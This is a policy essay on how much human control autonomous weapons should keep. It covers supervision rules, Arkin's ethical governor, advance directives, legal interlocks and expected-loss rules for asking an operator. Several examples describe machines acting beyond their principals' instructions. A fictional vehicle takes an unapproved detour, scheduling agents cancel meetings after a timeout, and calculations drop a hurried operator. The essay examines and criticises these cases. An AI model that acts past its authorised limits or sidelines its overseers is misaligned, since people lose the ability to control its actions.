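In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, objects even to a milder uniform rule, that a human must supervise every weapon in real time and be able to switch it off. His example is an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which picks out an armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 operators, and he thinks commanders might use unguided weapons instead, which would do more harm to civilians. If-then rules can accommodate this example, because a pilot who releases the munitions over a particular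 group of tanks has chosen the targets, much as in the salvo.

Sharkey's psychological objection is harder for Amoroso and Tamburrini to answer. They adopted his scale but reworded level 4, where his objection is strongest. His version gives the human "restricted time to veto", whereas theirs mentions only a supervisor who can override and abort, even though the operator still has just 6 seconds to do so.

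### Control exercised in planning

Amoroso and Tamburrini oppose what they call the Dutch approach. They attribute it to the Dutch government, but they cite *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), a report by two of the government's advisory bodies, AIV and CAVV. The report distinguishes a narrow loop, in which a weapon selects and attacks a target, from the wider loop of planning, in which people set objectives, choose weapons and consider nearby civilians. People also fix the type of target, the area and the time, and the weapon then follows their rules. They therefore make the real decision to use force earlier, when they activate the weapon. A commander making that decision must know, for example, how likely the weapon is to misread its sensors.

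*NATO's targeting process* (Roorda, 2015) gives the best defence of this view. Every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can influence what it does. A sniper reaches it by pulling the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes some time after launch. For a machine sent to find and destroy tanks, it comes at launch, although the machine fires later. The law of armed conflict requires lawful results, but it does not require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians. The important question is how well the person at the point of no return foresaw the weapon's effects.

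NATO's procedure requires a great deal of work before that point. Staff analyse the commander's goals, develop and validate targets, compare the available weapons and assign them. The unit that will carry out the attack then repeats these steps in more detail. If the person deciding is not convinced that the effects will be lawful, they can shrink the area, shorten the mission, restrict it to targets that look unlike anything civilian nearby, or cancel it. Roorda expects commanders to restrict sophisticated weapons more than simple ones, because commanders will find the sophisticated ones harder to predict.

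Amoroso and Tamburrini accept much of this for planned attacks but think it works badly for dynamic targeting, the pursuit of targets that turn up during an operation. If the weapon loiters for hours, civilians may arrive long after the last human decision. The state still has a duty of care towards them but has left itself no way to fulfil it.

Roorda would answer that a commander who cannot foresee the effects must not launch. This rule relies on commanders to judge the limits of their own foresight while under pressure to strike. The Pentagon has shown such restraint at least once. According to Work, it developed and successfully tested LOCAAS, a weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers, but never fielded it. Its leaders worried that the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer.

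The law does not settle the dispute. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland finds that humanitarian law sets no fixed type or degree of intervention and requires only that people can intervene enough to meet their usual duties. How much is enough plausibly varies with the situation, which suits if-then rules, but a commander could apply the same test without a treaty.

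### The rules as code

If states adopted the guidance as it stands, an engineer might write it like this:

```
DEFENCE        if the weapon only defends a site or vehicle      -> L4
PLANNED        if people chose and located this target earlier   -> L3
EMPTY          if the targets are people or crewed vehicles
               and no civilians are in the attack area           -> L3
UNPREDICTABLE  if the weapon loiters, swarms or uses
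               learned decision-making                           -> L2
CIVILIANS      if civilians or civilian objects are in the
               attack area                                       -> L2
OTHERWISE                                                        -> L2
```

Each level is a minimum, so L2 also permits L1. The engineer added the CIVILIANS line. Amoroso and Tamburrini want rules to give special consideration to civilians but don't specify a level for when civilians are present, so the code uses the default. The attack area is the space where the weapon looks for targets. For an air-defence battery, this is part of the sky, not the town below it. If the town counted, no battery protecting an inhabited place could qualify for L4.

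In the first case, rockets are flying towards a base, and the battery can attack only rockets. The sky is otherwise empty, and the software uses fixed rules. Only DEFENCE applies, so the level is L4, at which the battery fires unless the operator stops it. Sharkey would forbid this, but Roorda would allow it if the commander had good reason to expect lawful effects.

The second case is a planned strike. Weeks ago, staff located a military radar station on a hill with no houses, and they have now sent a missile that can hit only that site. PLANNED applies, and the level is L3. Before approving, the operator checks the latest picture for changes, such as an ambulance at the gate. This check is harder than it looks, because automation bias makes people bad at noticing what has changed.

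In the third case, an armed drone circles over a road, looking for army lorries among the civilian traffic. UNPREDICTABLE and CIVILIANS both apply, and both give L2. The drone might show the operator three lorries, and the operator attacks one or none. Under the planning view, the drone could do the same job at L5 if the commander had limited it to a short enough stretch of road and a short enough time. Sharkey would worry even about L2, because an operator in a hurry tends to choose the first target on a ranked list.

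### A base beside an air corridor

Now suppose the base lies beside a civil air corridor, and airliners regularly cross the sky its battery searches for bombers and missiles. Both rules' conditions are true, so DEFENCE gives L4 and CIVILIANS gives L2.

Many programs test their conditions from top to bottom and stop at the first match. With DEFENCE at the top, as above, the battery runs at L4, and an airliner that strays from the corridor with a dead transponder is in danger whenever the operator is busy. If the engineer moves CIVILIANS to the top, the battery runs at L2 and holds fire until the operator picks a target. That protects the airliner, but the operator has to pick the fast missile from a list within 6 seconds or it hits the base. The order of these two lines determines whether the passengers or the garrison bear the risk, and an engineer might have chosen that order just to keep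 the program tidy.

The rules therefore need an explicit order of priority. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not supply one, although they call loitering, learning and swarming a "compelling factor" in favour of L1 and L2, which suggests that the stricter level should take priority. The rules can conflict even when no airliners are present, because a purely defensive battery that identifies its targets with a trained neural network matches both DEFENCE and UNPREDICTABLE.

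The simplest way to resolve conflicts between rules is to apply the strictest matching level of human control. This always gives an answer, and the order in which the engineer lists the rules doesn't affect it. However, any base near civil air traffic loses most of its defence against fast missiles, which few defence ministries would accept.

A better solution is to apply the rules to each track instead of the whole sky. Airliners do not fly at 800 metres a second, so the CIVILIANS rule need not apply to a track at that speed, and the battery can handle it at L4. A track at 250 metres a second might be an airliner, so it gets L2, and the operator has the 75 seconds worked out earlier. Both results are sensible, but a slow cruise missile can still bring the two rules into conflict. If it appears over a ridge 25 kilometres away at an airliner's speed, it reaches the last firing point, at 15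 kilometres, in 40 seconds. The battery needs 25 of those seconds, which leaves the operator 15. Only the order of priority can then determine which rule prevails.

### Establishing the conditions

If a sensor is used to check a condition such as "no civilians are in the attack area", software must recognise civilians by some coded pattern, such as a shape or a heat signature. Weapons that strike on sensor data already recognise their targets in this way. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British campaign group Article 36, uses "target profile" for the set of conditions under which such a weapon applies force. If the software mistakes a farmer's lorry for an army one, the same mistake may lead it to report that the area contains no civilians, which lowers the level of human control when a human is most needed.

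A person can check for civilians independently of the software, but may be looking at an hour-old picture. Amoroso and Tamburrini are inconsistent about who should check. In their summary, a human must confirm that no civilians are present before L3 is enough. In the body of the report, the absence of civilians is only a condition, and the human's task is to look for enemies who are wounded or surrendering. An engineer would write a different program from each version, because only the summary assigns the check for civilians to a particular person.

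Conditions can also change after launch. Suppose a missile takes 10 minutes to reach its target and civilian cars in the region travel at 20 metres a second. A car can cover 12 kilometres in that time, so an area that must be empty on impact needs an empty margin of 12 kilometres around it at launch. A 30-second flight would need a margin of only 600 metres. The code can use this calculation to give each condition an expiry time and go back to L2 when the time runs out.

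That helps only if the operator can still reach the weapon. According to Work, a data link would have let LOCAAS request new instructions, but it would have cost more and created new vulnerabilities. Without a link, commanders have to rely on precautions like those Roorda lists, such as shorter missions, a cordon around the target or an advance warning.

Nor can any finite list cover every case. An uncrewed ship that defends itself against missiles qualifies for L4 under the body of Amoroso and Tamburrini's report, which covers all purely defensive weapons, but not under the summary, which mentions only sites and vehicles with people in them. Their best reply is the default. If no exception clearly applies, a human chooses the target. An engineer can treat missing information in the same way:

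```
level = L2
if every condition of at least one agreed exception is known to be true:
    level = the strictest level among those exceptions
if UNPREDICTABLE or CIVILIANS is true or unknown:
    level = L2
```

Some algorithms calculate from probabilities how much doubt justifies asking a human, but here any doubt is enough.

The default does not help when a situation fits an exception but includes something its drafters overlooked. Suppose a battery runs at L4 because it may attack only missiles and no airliners fly in the area. If the radar misclassifies a returning friendly jet as a missile, the battery shoots unless the operator intervenes. Amoroso and Tamburrini list friendly forces among the where-properties, but neither their guidance nor the code assigns a level to them. They propose that states tell one another which weapons they want to exempt and why, and perhaps keep records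 of each engagement for a treaty body to inspect. Other governments could then notice the risk to friendly jets before an accident, and investigators could learn from the records afterwards.

An enemy can also exploit the default. If it jams the sensors that look for airliners, CIVILIANS becomes unknown, and the battery starts waiting for the operator to choose targets just as the missiles arrive. Soldiers should arguably bear this risk, because the law requires attackers to presume in cases of doubt that a person is a civilian. This argument is weaker if the battery protects a town, because more human control over the launch then puts civilians in more danger. States would have to decide in advance whether a jammed sensor should count as doubt.

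## Software checks on each attack and authority set before a mission

The if-then rules set how much a human must do in an attack, but they do not test whether the attack is lawful. If a drone at L2 shows its operator three army lorries and the operator picks the one parked outside a hospital, no rule prevents the attack. Engineers and lawyers have proposed adding software inside the weapon that checks every attack against coded rules before the weapon can fire. They have also proposed recording, before the mission, what a commander has authorised the weapon to do by itself. Both can work when nobody is available at the moment of attack, so they are attractive for very fast engagements and for weapons that lose contact with their base.

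### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, the Georgia Tech roboticist, developed the best-known check of this kind between 2007 and 2009 and called it the ethical governor. It controls a single variable in the robot's software, the permission to fire. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe the two lists of constraints that set this variable. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and describe attacks that the robot must never carry out. Obligations come from the orders for a particular mission, and describe what the robot must attack. The rule that combines them is short:

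```
permission_to_fire = (at least one obligation applies)
                     and (no prohibition applies)
```

Suppose a drone has an obligation to attack army lorries on a certain road before 9 o'clock, and a prohibition on attacks within 200 metres of a hospital. If it finds an army lorry on the open road at 7, it fires. If the lorry is beside the hospital, the prohibition blocks the attack. If the drone finds an enemy tank instead, no prohibition applies, but it holds fire because nobody gave it an obligation to attack tanks. The law would permit that attack, but Arkin and colleagues consider permission too weak a basis for killing, partly because a specific obligation makes it easier to establish who is responsible.

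The governor therefore withholds fire from any target that nobody has listed. When a target is listed, a robot with an obligation to fire and no prohibition against it must fire unless the operator stops it. A human soldier has more discretion, and may let the driver of an army lorry go because he looks about fifteen, even if the law allows the shot.

Once an attack has passed both tests, the governor selects a weapon and a release point that limit civilian harm. In an invented example, a large bomb has a 95 per cent chance of destroying the lorry and an expected toll of 0.4 civilian deaths, while a small missile fired from the north has an 80 per cent chance and an expected toll of 0.05. If the mission requires at least a 75 per cent chance, the software picks the missile. Ranking the options is easy once the numbers exist, but somebody still has to estimate them, set the 75 per cent minimum,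 and decide when even the least harmful option would cause excessive harm.

Arkin and colleagues did not want machine learning in the parts of the software that apply these constraints, because an operator cannot predict what a learning system will do. One component may adjust the list of constraints after a mission, but never during one, and the operator must know about every change before the next launch.

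The governor exists as a prototype. In his UNODA paper, Arkin also describes related work at the US Naval Postgraduate School, where researchers gave unmanned undersea vehicles similar checks and tested them on search missions. The vehicles stayed out of forbidden areas and still completed the search. The result is encouraging, but this kind of prohibition is easy to follow because a vehicle can compare its position with a map. A prohibition on attacking the wounded is harder because the software must recognise a wounded person. In 2017, Arkin placed the field in the very early stages of basic research and thought battlefield use was probably a decade or two away.

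### Accepting responsibility before launch

The governor applies constraints that people wrote, so Arkin and colleagues added a program to make clear who answers for them. They call it the responsibility advisor, and it takes the user through five steps before a mission:

1. The user enters a name, a military identity number and the date of their last training, and a server checks these details.
2. The user selects a mission from a library that a superior has already approved.
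3. The program displays each obligation in plain language, one at a time, with related cases from the news. The user has to accept every one.
4. The program displays any prohibitions that have changed since the user's training, and the user has to accept these too.
5. The user types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The program then passes the constraints to the governor. Operators have to remember unchanged prohibitions from the training course, although when they are about to launch a robot they need these as much as the obligations.

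Under this scheme, responsibility falls on the operator, the people who write the rules of engagement and the people who translate those rules into code. If the rules forbid attacks "near" a mosque and a programmer enters 200 metres, the programmer has decided that the rule does not protect people 250 metres away. Philosophers disagree about whether accepting responsibility in advance makes a person morally responsible for what the robot later does.

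Arkin and colleagues tested the advisor on two missions, with an experimenter playing a new user. The first re-enacted a news report from September 2006, in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. In the simulation, the software correctly identified the fighters and had a suitable weapon, but the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. The advisor displayed both the obligation to fire on the fighters and the prohibition on firing near such property. The second mission came from video footage of an Apache helicopter crew who fired on three men laying a roadside bomb. Two died, and the crew was then told to kill the third, who was wounded. The advisor displayed the user's duties towards prisoners and under the laws of war.

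In the test, the program displayed the relevant rules for two missions whose correct answers its designers already knew. The only user was an experimenter and there was no comparison group, so the test could not show whether the display changes what people do. Arkin and colleagues said further experiments would compare advised and unadvised users. They had implemented only part of the advisor and described the work as a proof of concept, with constraints that might not capture everything a battlefield requires.

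### Reversing the governor

An operator can reverse the governor's decision in either direction:

| Governor | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No override | Weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Override | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | No override | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | Override | Weapon cannot fire |

One operator can override the system to stop an attack instantly and without explanation, as with an emergency stop. An override to release a weapon that the governor has blocked takes coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The program first displays every prohibition the attack would violate, and the operator has to acknowledge each one. If such an override goes ahead, the program reports it at once to higher authorities, including lawyers in the US military and international bodies.

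Arkin and colleagues base the case for a release override on the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that leaders may break the laws of war in the face of an imminent catastrophe, if they accept the guilt. They think a machine should never make that decision, but perhaps a human should be able to. However, they do not recommend the override and suggest that it may be wiser to leave it out, so that the system can err only by not firing. That seems the better choice, because a drone operator and the next officer up should not be the ones to decide that an emergency is grave enough to excuse a war crime.

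The table has the form of an exclusive OR, in which the override flips whatever the governor has decided, and Arkin and colleagues propose implementing it that way. Taken literally, this is dangerous. Suppose the governor permits an attack on a lorry and the operator overrides it to stop the attack. A moment later the lorry pulls up beside a school, and the governor withdraws its own permission. If the override is still switched on, it now turns "do not fire" into "fire", and the operator's stop command has released the weapon. The two-person procedure should prevent this, but only if the program applies it again every time the governor changes its setting. It is simpler to keep the two commands apart:

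```
permission_to_fire = (governor_permits or two_person_release)
                     and not operator_stop
```

With this version, a stop command always takes priority.

### A limit for every subsystem

The governor tests the attack as a whole, after other software has made a chain of smaller decisions. In 2010 Gillespie and West, writing on the legal requirements for unmanned aircraft, proposed giving each subsystem in that chain an "authorised power", a stated limit on what it may decide. Any decision beyond that limit would go to a human.

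In the air-defence battery, for instance, the radar software might be authorised to open tracks but not to label them. The classifier might be authorised to label a track as a missile if the object is flying faster than 600 metres a second, while every slower track goes to the operator. The launch software could then fire only at tracks labelled "missile". The track of an airliner would always go to the operator, as would that of a slow cruise missile. This arrangement shows at which step a human takes part. Testers can also search the logs for any decision that a subsystem was not authorised to make.

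Even if every subsystem stays within its authority, the battery as a whole can still make a terrible mistake. If a missile and an airliner cross on the radar screen, the tracking software may confuse the two and attach the missile's label to the airliner. The launcher could then fire at the airliner, even though the tracker was authorized to maintain tracks, the classifier had labelled a real missile, and the launcher fired at a track with the right label. To prevent this, an engineer would have to anticipate the problem and add a limit for crossing tracks, such as sending both back for classification. Passing cases to a human also helps only if the human can deal with them. A classifier could stay within its limit and still send one operator 30 slow tracks in a minute, which leaves 2 seconds for each.

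### Decisions recorded in advance

Limits like these apply to a type of weapon, but a commander also needs limits for a particular mission. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes setting these in a document called an advance control directive. Devitt models it on the directives in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. Commanders would likewise make decisions in advance for operations that will leave them no time to think.

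Preparing the directive matters more than the document itself. A commander works through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and people who know the operation. The simulation can run at a speed that suits human thought, so a 6-second engagement might take ten minutes and a month of underwater patrol an hour. The commander then sets the machine's options and the conditions that trigger each one. The directive also records the weapon's vulnerabilities, the weather and terrain it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations, the commander's attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each function. During the mission, the machine compares what it senses with the situations in the directive and takes the action chosen for the one that matches. It keeps a record and sends it when communications resume.

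A directive also has to cover inaction. Devitt gives the example of an uncrewed vessel that finds a stranded boat and could help the people aboard, but only by revealing its position. If the commander did not consider this beforehand, the vessel has no instruction to help.

Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence suggesting that care directives often have no effect on the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and few conversations go deep enough to cover them. Planning for war should be harder still, since an enemy will try to create situations that the planners missed. Devitt answers that machines, unlike patients, can be restricted to functions for which planning works well enough, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. The first point is persuasive for a narrow task, such as shooting down missiles over open sea. The second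 is only partly an advantage, because patients who change their minds have often learned something new.

Devitt also worries about people treating serious decisions as box-ticking. The responsibility advisor has this weakness, because a user could accept ten obligations in ten seconds. Hours spent in simulation would be harder to fake, although a commander can be inattentive there too. Devitt offers a method for drawing up directives but reports no trial of it. Some of the tools for a trial exist in early form. One is an add-on for a military simulation that corrupts sensor readings and delays messages, so that planners can see how orders can fail.

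### Command by intent

Detailed plans can also be too rigid. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. Many Western armies prefer mission command, in which an officer tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them work out how. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in a paper also called *Meaningful Human Command*, want to extend this practice to machines. They argue that "meaningful human control" implies close supervision, which slows the machine and fails if an enemy jams the link. They propose that a human instead set the purpose and limits, and that the machine choose how to act within them.

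Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a fictional ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route over a faster, exposed one, and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey, the vehicle is to notify the commander with a recommendation. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message to the commander fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news partway through and approves. Hepworth and colleagues regard this as mission command working properly, because the vehicle served the commander's larger purpose of saving the soldier.

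This is sensible for an ambulance, since waiting beside the tree could kill the patient, but it would be alarming in a weapon. An armed vehicle with the same software might travel two kilometres outside its permitted area because the commander's larger purpose was to destroy a convoy, and the commander would hear about it only afterwards. The US directive rules this out by requiring a weapon to stop or get further input from the operator. A programmer would also have to resolve an ambiguity in the example, because "notify me with a recommendation" can mean "send a message and carry on" or "send a message and wait for an answer", which require different programs.

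Hepworth and colleagues accept that one part of mission command, mutual trust, does not transfer to machines, and that shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative transfer only in some contexts. This gap is serious, since human officers give subordinates freedom largely because they share training and culture. Designers would have to replace that shared training and culture with constraints and preferences in software. The vehicle in the story is evidence only of what its authors hope such software could do.

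### Legal limits built into the machine

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, favour limits that the machine cannot relax. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture is a general design for AI agents in business, government and war. In a weapon, the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan would become legal documents with clauses that software can execute. A register would link these documents to that weapon and to a named officer. Before each act, a "legal interlock" would check the act against the clauses, then allow it, deny it or escalate it to a human. A dedicated chip would enforce the result so that other software in the weapon could not ignore it.

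The interlock does much the same job as Arkin's governor, but the architecture adds a chain of authority. If a commander authorises a drone that directs ten smaller drones, none of the ten receives more authority than the first drone had. An officer's approval of an escalated attack covers only that attack. For some classes of attack, the clauses can require both a commander and a legal officer to agree. The weapon can lose all its authority if it changes through learning in a way that was not authorised.

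Blycha and colleagues also try to keep operators from approving by reflex. Their clauses set an expected rate of escalations, and if there are far more than expected, they restrict what the machine may do or require a second approver. This is a reasonable protection for a tired operator, but an enemy who can provoke doubtful cases could use it to shut down a battery's defences.

They acknowledge that the clauses do not constrain anything their drafters left out. Arkin's prohibitions have the same weakness. For weapons, the architecture is still a design. The simulation meant to compare its safeguards has not yet been done, and the patent applications for the chip are provisional.

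### When the link fails

Arkin lists disrupted communications among the reasons for giving robots autonomy, since armies want them to carry on as a soldier would. A designer can program a weapon that loses its link to abort the mission, hold its fire and wait, or continue within limits set beforehand. Suppose a drone is watching a quiet track for army lorries, with authority to attack until 9 o'clock, and loses its link at 7.10.

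If the drone aborts, it flies home or destroys itself. Friendly troops who were relying on it bear most of the risk, and people on the ground bear some if it destroys itself over a village. Aborting also gives the enemy an easy defence, because a jammer can send every drone home.

If the drone holds, it circles without attacking until the link returns. This does little harm in a short outage, but in a long one the troops remain exposed, the drone may be shot down, and it will have to abort anyway when its fuel runs low. An interceptor already flying towards an aircraft cannot hold, so it can only continue, turn away or blow itself up.

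If the drone continues within its limits, much of the risk moves to people whom the commander could not have seen at 7.10. They include civilians who have since turned onto the track, enemy soldiers who want to surrender and friendly troops who have advanced faster than planned. If civilian vehicles arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* an hour, the chance that at least one has arrived after *t* hours is

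*P* = 1 − e^(−*λt*).

If one vehicle arrives every two hours on average, *λ* is 0.5 per hour. The chance that at least one has arrived is 22 per cent after half an hour and 60 per cent by 9 o'clock. This chance measures how quickly the scene the commander approved goes out of date. Not every arrival leads to a wrongful attack, because the drone may recognise a civilian car.

An order to recall a weapon also works only once the weapon receives it. Under the design by Blycha and colleagues, a weapon without a link keeps its authority until it reaches the limits on area, period and types of target. If the two sides agree a ceasefire at 7.15, the drone may therefore keep its authority to attack for another hour and three quarters. Some clauses run on a remote server, and only when the link returns. Any clause that could forbid an attack would have to be on the weapon itself so that it could be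 checked before the attack.

An engineer can reduce both problems by making the authority expire a fixed time after the last contact. To keep the chance of a new civilian vehicle below 5 per cent, the drone on the track would have to stop attacking after about 6 minutes. It could then hold for as long as its fuel allowed before flying home. Shortening the period protects people on the track but gives less protection to the troops who need the drone, so the commander should set it in the orders rather than leave it to a programmer's default.

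If a battery that defends a town stops, for example when an enemy jams its sensors, the townspeople are at risk. Continuing is easier to justify here, provided that the battery is allowed to attack only missiles and that airliners stay out of that part of the sky.

### The labels behind the rules

All these checks depend on how the software classifies what is in front of it. A prohibition on attacking ambulances does not protect an ambulance that the classifier has labelled an army lorry. In the cemetery scenario the software had identified the fighters correctly, so the test could not show what happens when a label is wrong.

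Small error rates matter a great deal when most objects in view are civilian. Suppose 1,000 lorries use a road and 10 of them belong to the army. The classifier recognises 90 per cent of the army lorries and mislabels only 1 per cent of the civilian ones. It labels 9 army lorries and about 10 civilian ones as targets. If no other prohibition applies, a governor that executes its rules perfectly will permit all 19 attacks, and more than half of them will kill civilians.

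Arkin replies in his UNODA paper that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure what it is looking at, where a frightened soldier might shoot. He also expects robots to acquire better sensors than human eyes and to combine information from more sources, and faster, than a person could. He is comparing future robots with soldiers, who also misidentify targets, so a robot could make mistakes and still spare lives.

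Holding fire in doubtful cases can help a great deal. If a stricter setting recognises only half of the army lorries but mislabels just one civilian lorry in 5,000, about one attack in 26 is wrong, though five army lorries get through. But holding fire works best for a robot that risks nobody except itself. A battery that waits for certainty endangers the garrison, and a drone that waits endangers the troops it was sent to support.

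Caution also does not help when the software is confident and wrong. Devitt describes a sensor that is 95 per cent confident it sees an enemy truck, when the enemy has put out cardboard wheels to fool it. Fog could also make every vehicle look like a truck. A second sensor of a different kind offers some protection. If two sensors each mislabel 1 per cent of civilian lorries, and their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same lorry only once in 10,000 cases. But the errors are no longer independent when an enemy builds a decoy that deceives both sensors, and Devitt warns that a creative adversary could plant false evidence across several types of data.

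Blycha and colleagues propose that the interlock refuse data whose origin or integrity it cannot verify. This protects against forged or altered messages, but a genuine camera can still send an authentic picture of cardboard wheels. The picture may also deceive an operator, especially if it arrives already labeled. Testers could check Arkin's comparison by showing the same scenes, including decoys, to the software and to trained soldiers, and counting the wrongful attacks each would make.

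## Algorithms that calculate when to ask a human

A classifier usually attaches a confidence score to its label, such as "hostile, 95 per cent". If-then rules and ethical governors make little use of this score, but some designs base the whole allocation rule on it. For each case, the program estimates the expected loss from acting, doing nothing and asking a human, then chooses the option with the lowest loss. Researchers developed most of these methods for civilian tasks such as reading printed characters, diagnosing illness and rescheduling meetings. The mathematics would also work for weapons, where some assumptions that do little harm in an office become dangerous.

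### Refusing to answer

A machine that has to name every printed character will guess at the smudged ones. C. K. Chow proposed a rule in 1957, and developed it in 1970, that lets the machine decline to answer for a fixed penalty each time. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form of the rule, in which the machine declines whenever the expected loss from answering equals or exceeds the penalty for declining.

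If there are only two possible answers and every mistake carries a penalty of 1, the rule has two thresholds. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for refusing to answer is 0.2. The machine then answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and otherwise refuses. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to "yes", so the machine only has to determine on which side of a threshold a case falls.

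Suppose the air-defence battery assigns a penalty of 100 to shooting a harmless aircraft, 10 to missing an attacker, and a flat 4 to passing the case to an operator. If *p* is the probability that the aircraft is hostile, the expected penalty is 100 × (1 − *p*) for firing and 10 × *p* for holding fire. The battery fires when the first is below 4, which means *p* above 0.96, and holds fire when the second is below 4, which means *p* below 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.96, it passes the case to the operator.

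A fixed penalty for every case the machine declines to decide represents the operator poorly, because operators also make mistakes, and they make more of them on some cases than on others.

### Counting the operator's mistakes

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a simple way to decide whether a human or a machine should watch a system for failures. The designer estimates the probability of a failure, how often the human and the machine would each miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, and the harm or benefit of each outcome. The job goes to whichever has the better expected value. The same method can compare different modes of automation, so it can also compare firing, holding fire and asking a human.

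The figures in the following example are illustrative. An unidentified aircraft approaches the base, and it is hostile with probability 0.95. A wrongful shot costs 100, a missed attacker 10, and asking the operator 2, for the delay and the demand on their attention. An attentive operator approves 90 per cent of attacks on hostile aircraft and 20 per cent of attacks on harmless ones. The expected costs are:

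- Fire alone: 0.05 × 100 = 5
- Hold fire: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- Ask: 2 + (0.95 × 0.10 × 10) + (0.05 × 0.20 × 100) = 3.95

The system asks the operator because asking has the lowest expected loss. Now suppose that a hurried operator approves 98 per cent of attacks on hostile aircraft and 80 per cent of attacks on harmless ones. In the third row of the table, the operator is attentive again, but the loss from a wrongful shot is raised to 1,000.

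| Case | Fire alone | Hold fire | Ask | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive operator | 5 | 9.5 | 3.95 | Ask |
| Hurried operator | 5 | 9.5 | 6.19 | Fire alone |
| Attentive operator, wrongful shot costs 1,000 | 50 | 9.5 | 12.95 | Hold fire |

When the operator is hurried, the system fires without asking, so poor human attention becomes a reason to remove the human. Asking the attentive operator is worthwhile whenever *p* is between about 0.76 and 0.96, but asking the hurried operator never gives the lowest expected loss, whether *p* is 0.95 or any other value.

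The arithmetic is correct, and if its inputs are right, asking an operator who approves nearly everything wastes time. But the calculation compares only the options that the designer included. Restoring the operator's attention, perhaps by adding a second operator, would cut the expected loss from 5 to 3.95 per aircraft. The program cannot add staff, so its comparison leaves this option out. A designer also needs realistic error rates, which have to come from experiments with operators.

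In the third row, the system holds fire because even the attentive operator would approve one in five attacks on harmless aircraft, which is too many when the penalty for such an attack is 1,000. Raising that one penalty from 100 to 1,000 has therefore taken the decision away from the operator again, this time in favour of caution. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can put a number on civilian deaths, but a program of this kind needs one to run.

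The best allocation also depends on what the designer wants to minimise. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes a simulation that compared levels 5, 6 and 7 on the ten-level scale of automation during an emergency at a nuclear power plant. Level 6, at which the operator has a limited time to veto, gave the shortest expected time to finish the procedure. Level 7, at which the computer acts and then informs the operator, put the least mental load on the operator.

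### Asking with a time limit

The algorithms so far treat asking as a single event that always produces an answer. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe how this assumption failed in their research group at the University of Southern California. Members of the group had software assistants, all called Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered people for presentations. An early version learned from examples when to ask its user, but then waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room.

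The group then set a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided by itself. One Friday cancelled the weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third correctly followed a rule it had learned and postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with transfer-of-control strategies, which are sequences of steps planned in advance. H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent does. A step marked D changes the plan to allow more time, for example by delaying the meeting, so HDA means that the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting and finally decides itself. The program compares strategies using four estimates: how good each party's decision would be, how likely the human is to have answered by each moment, how much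 harm waiting would do, and how much harm changing the plan would do.

Under the model, the agent should take a decision back once the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the human's decision and its own. If the loss from waiting does not accelerate and the chance of an answer stays constant, the agent should leave the decision with the human indefinitely. Giving the human more time is most useful when the chance of an answer is moderate, because extra time makes little difference if the human is about to answer or is unlikely to answer at all.

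For the battery, nearly all the cost of waiting arises at the last firing point. Suppose that the attentive operator takes 30 seconds to answer on average, with the same chance of answering in each second. In the 75 seconds available for the slow aircraft, an answer arrives 92 per cent of the time. Asking first and firing if no answer comes then costs about 4.2:

(0.92 × 3.95) + (0.08 × 7) ≈ 4.2

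The 7 is the penalty for asking, getting no answer and then firing without a human. Since 4.2 is less than 5, the system asks. The fast missile leaves only 6 seconds, in which an answer arrives just 18 per cent of the time. With the other figures unchanged, the penalty for asking first rises to about 6.5, so the system fires at once. It treats the two cases differently even though nobody wrote a rule about speed.

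If the operator does not respond to the slow aircraft's track, the system fires, because at a probability of 0.95 the expected loss is 5 from firing and 9.5 from holding fire. This arrangement is veto control. Below a probability of about 0.91, holding fire has the lower expected loss, so the same program runs under approval control. Silence therefore allows an attack on a track marked "95 per cent" but prevents one on a track marked "90 per cent", and the screen would have to make this very clear. The calculation also assumes that silence carries no information, although an operator may be taking a long time because something about the track looks wrong.

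The battery could give the operator more time by leaving the target to a gun with a shorter range. If the last firing point moves from 15 kilometres to 5, the operator gets 115 seconds instead of 75 for the aircraft, and almost 19 instead of 6 for the missile. However, the base then has fewer chances to shoot again, and the wreckage falls closer to it.

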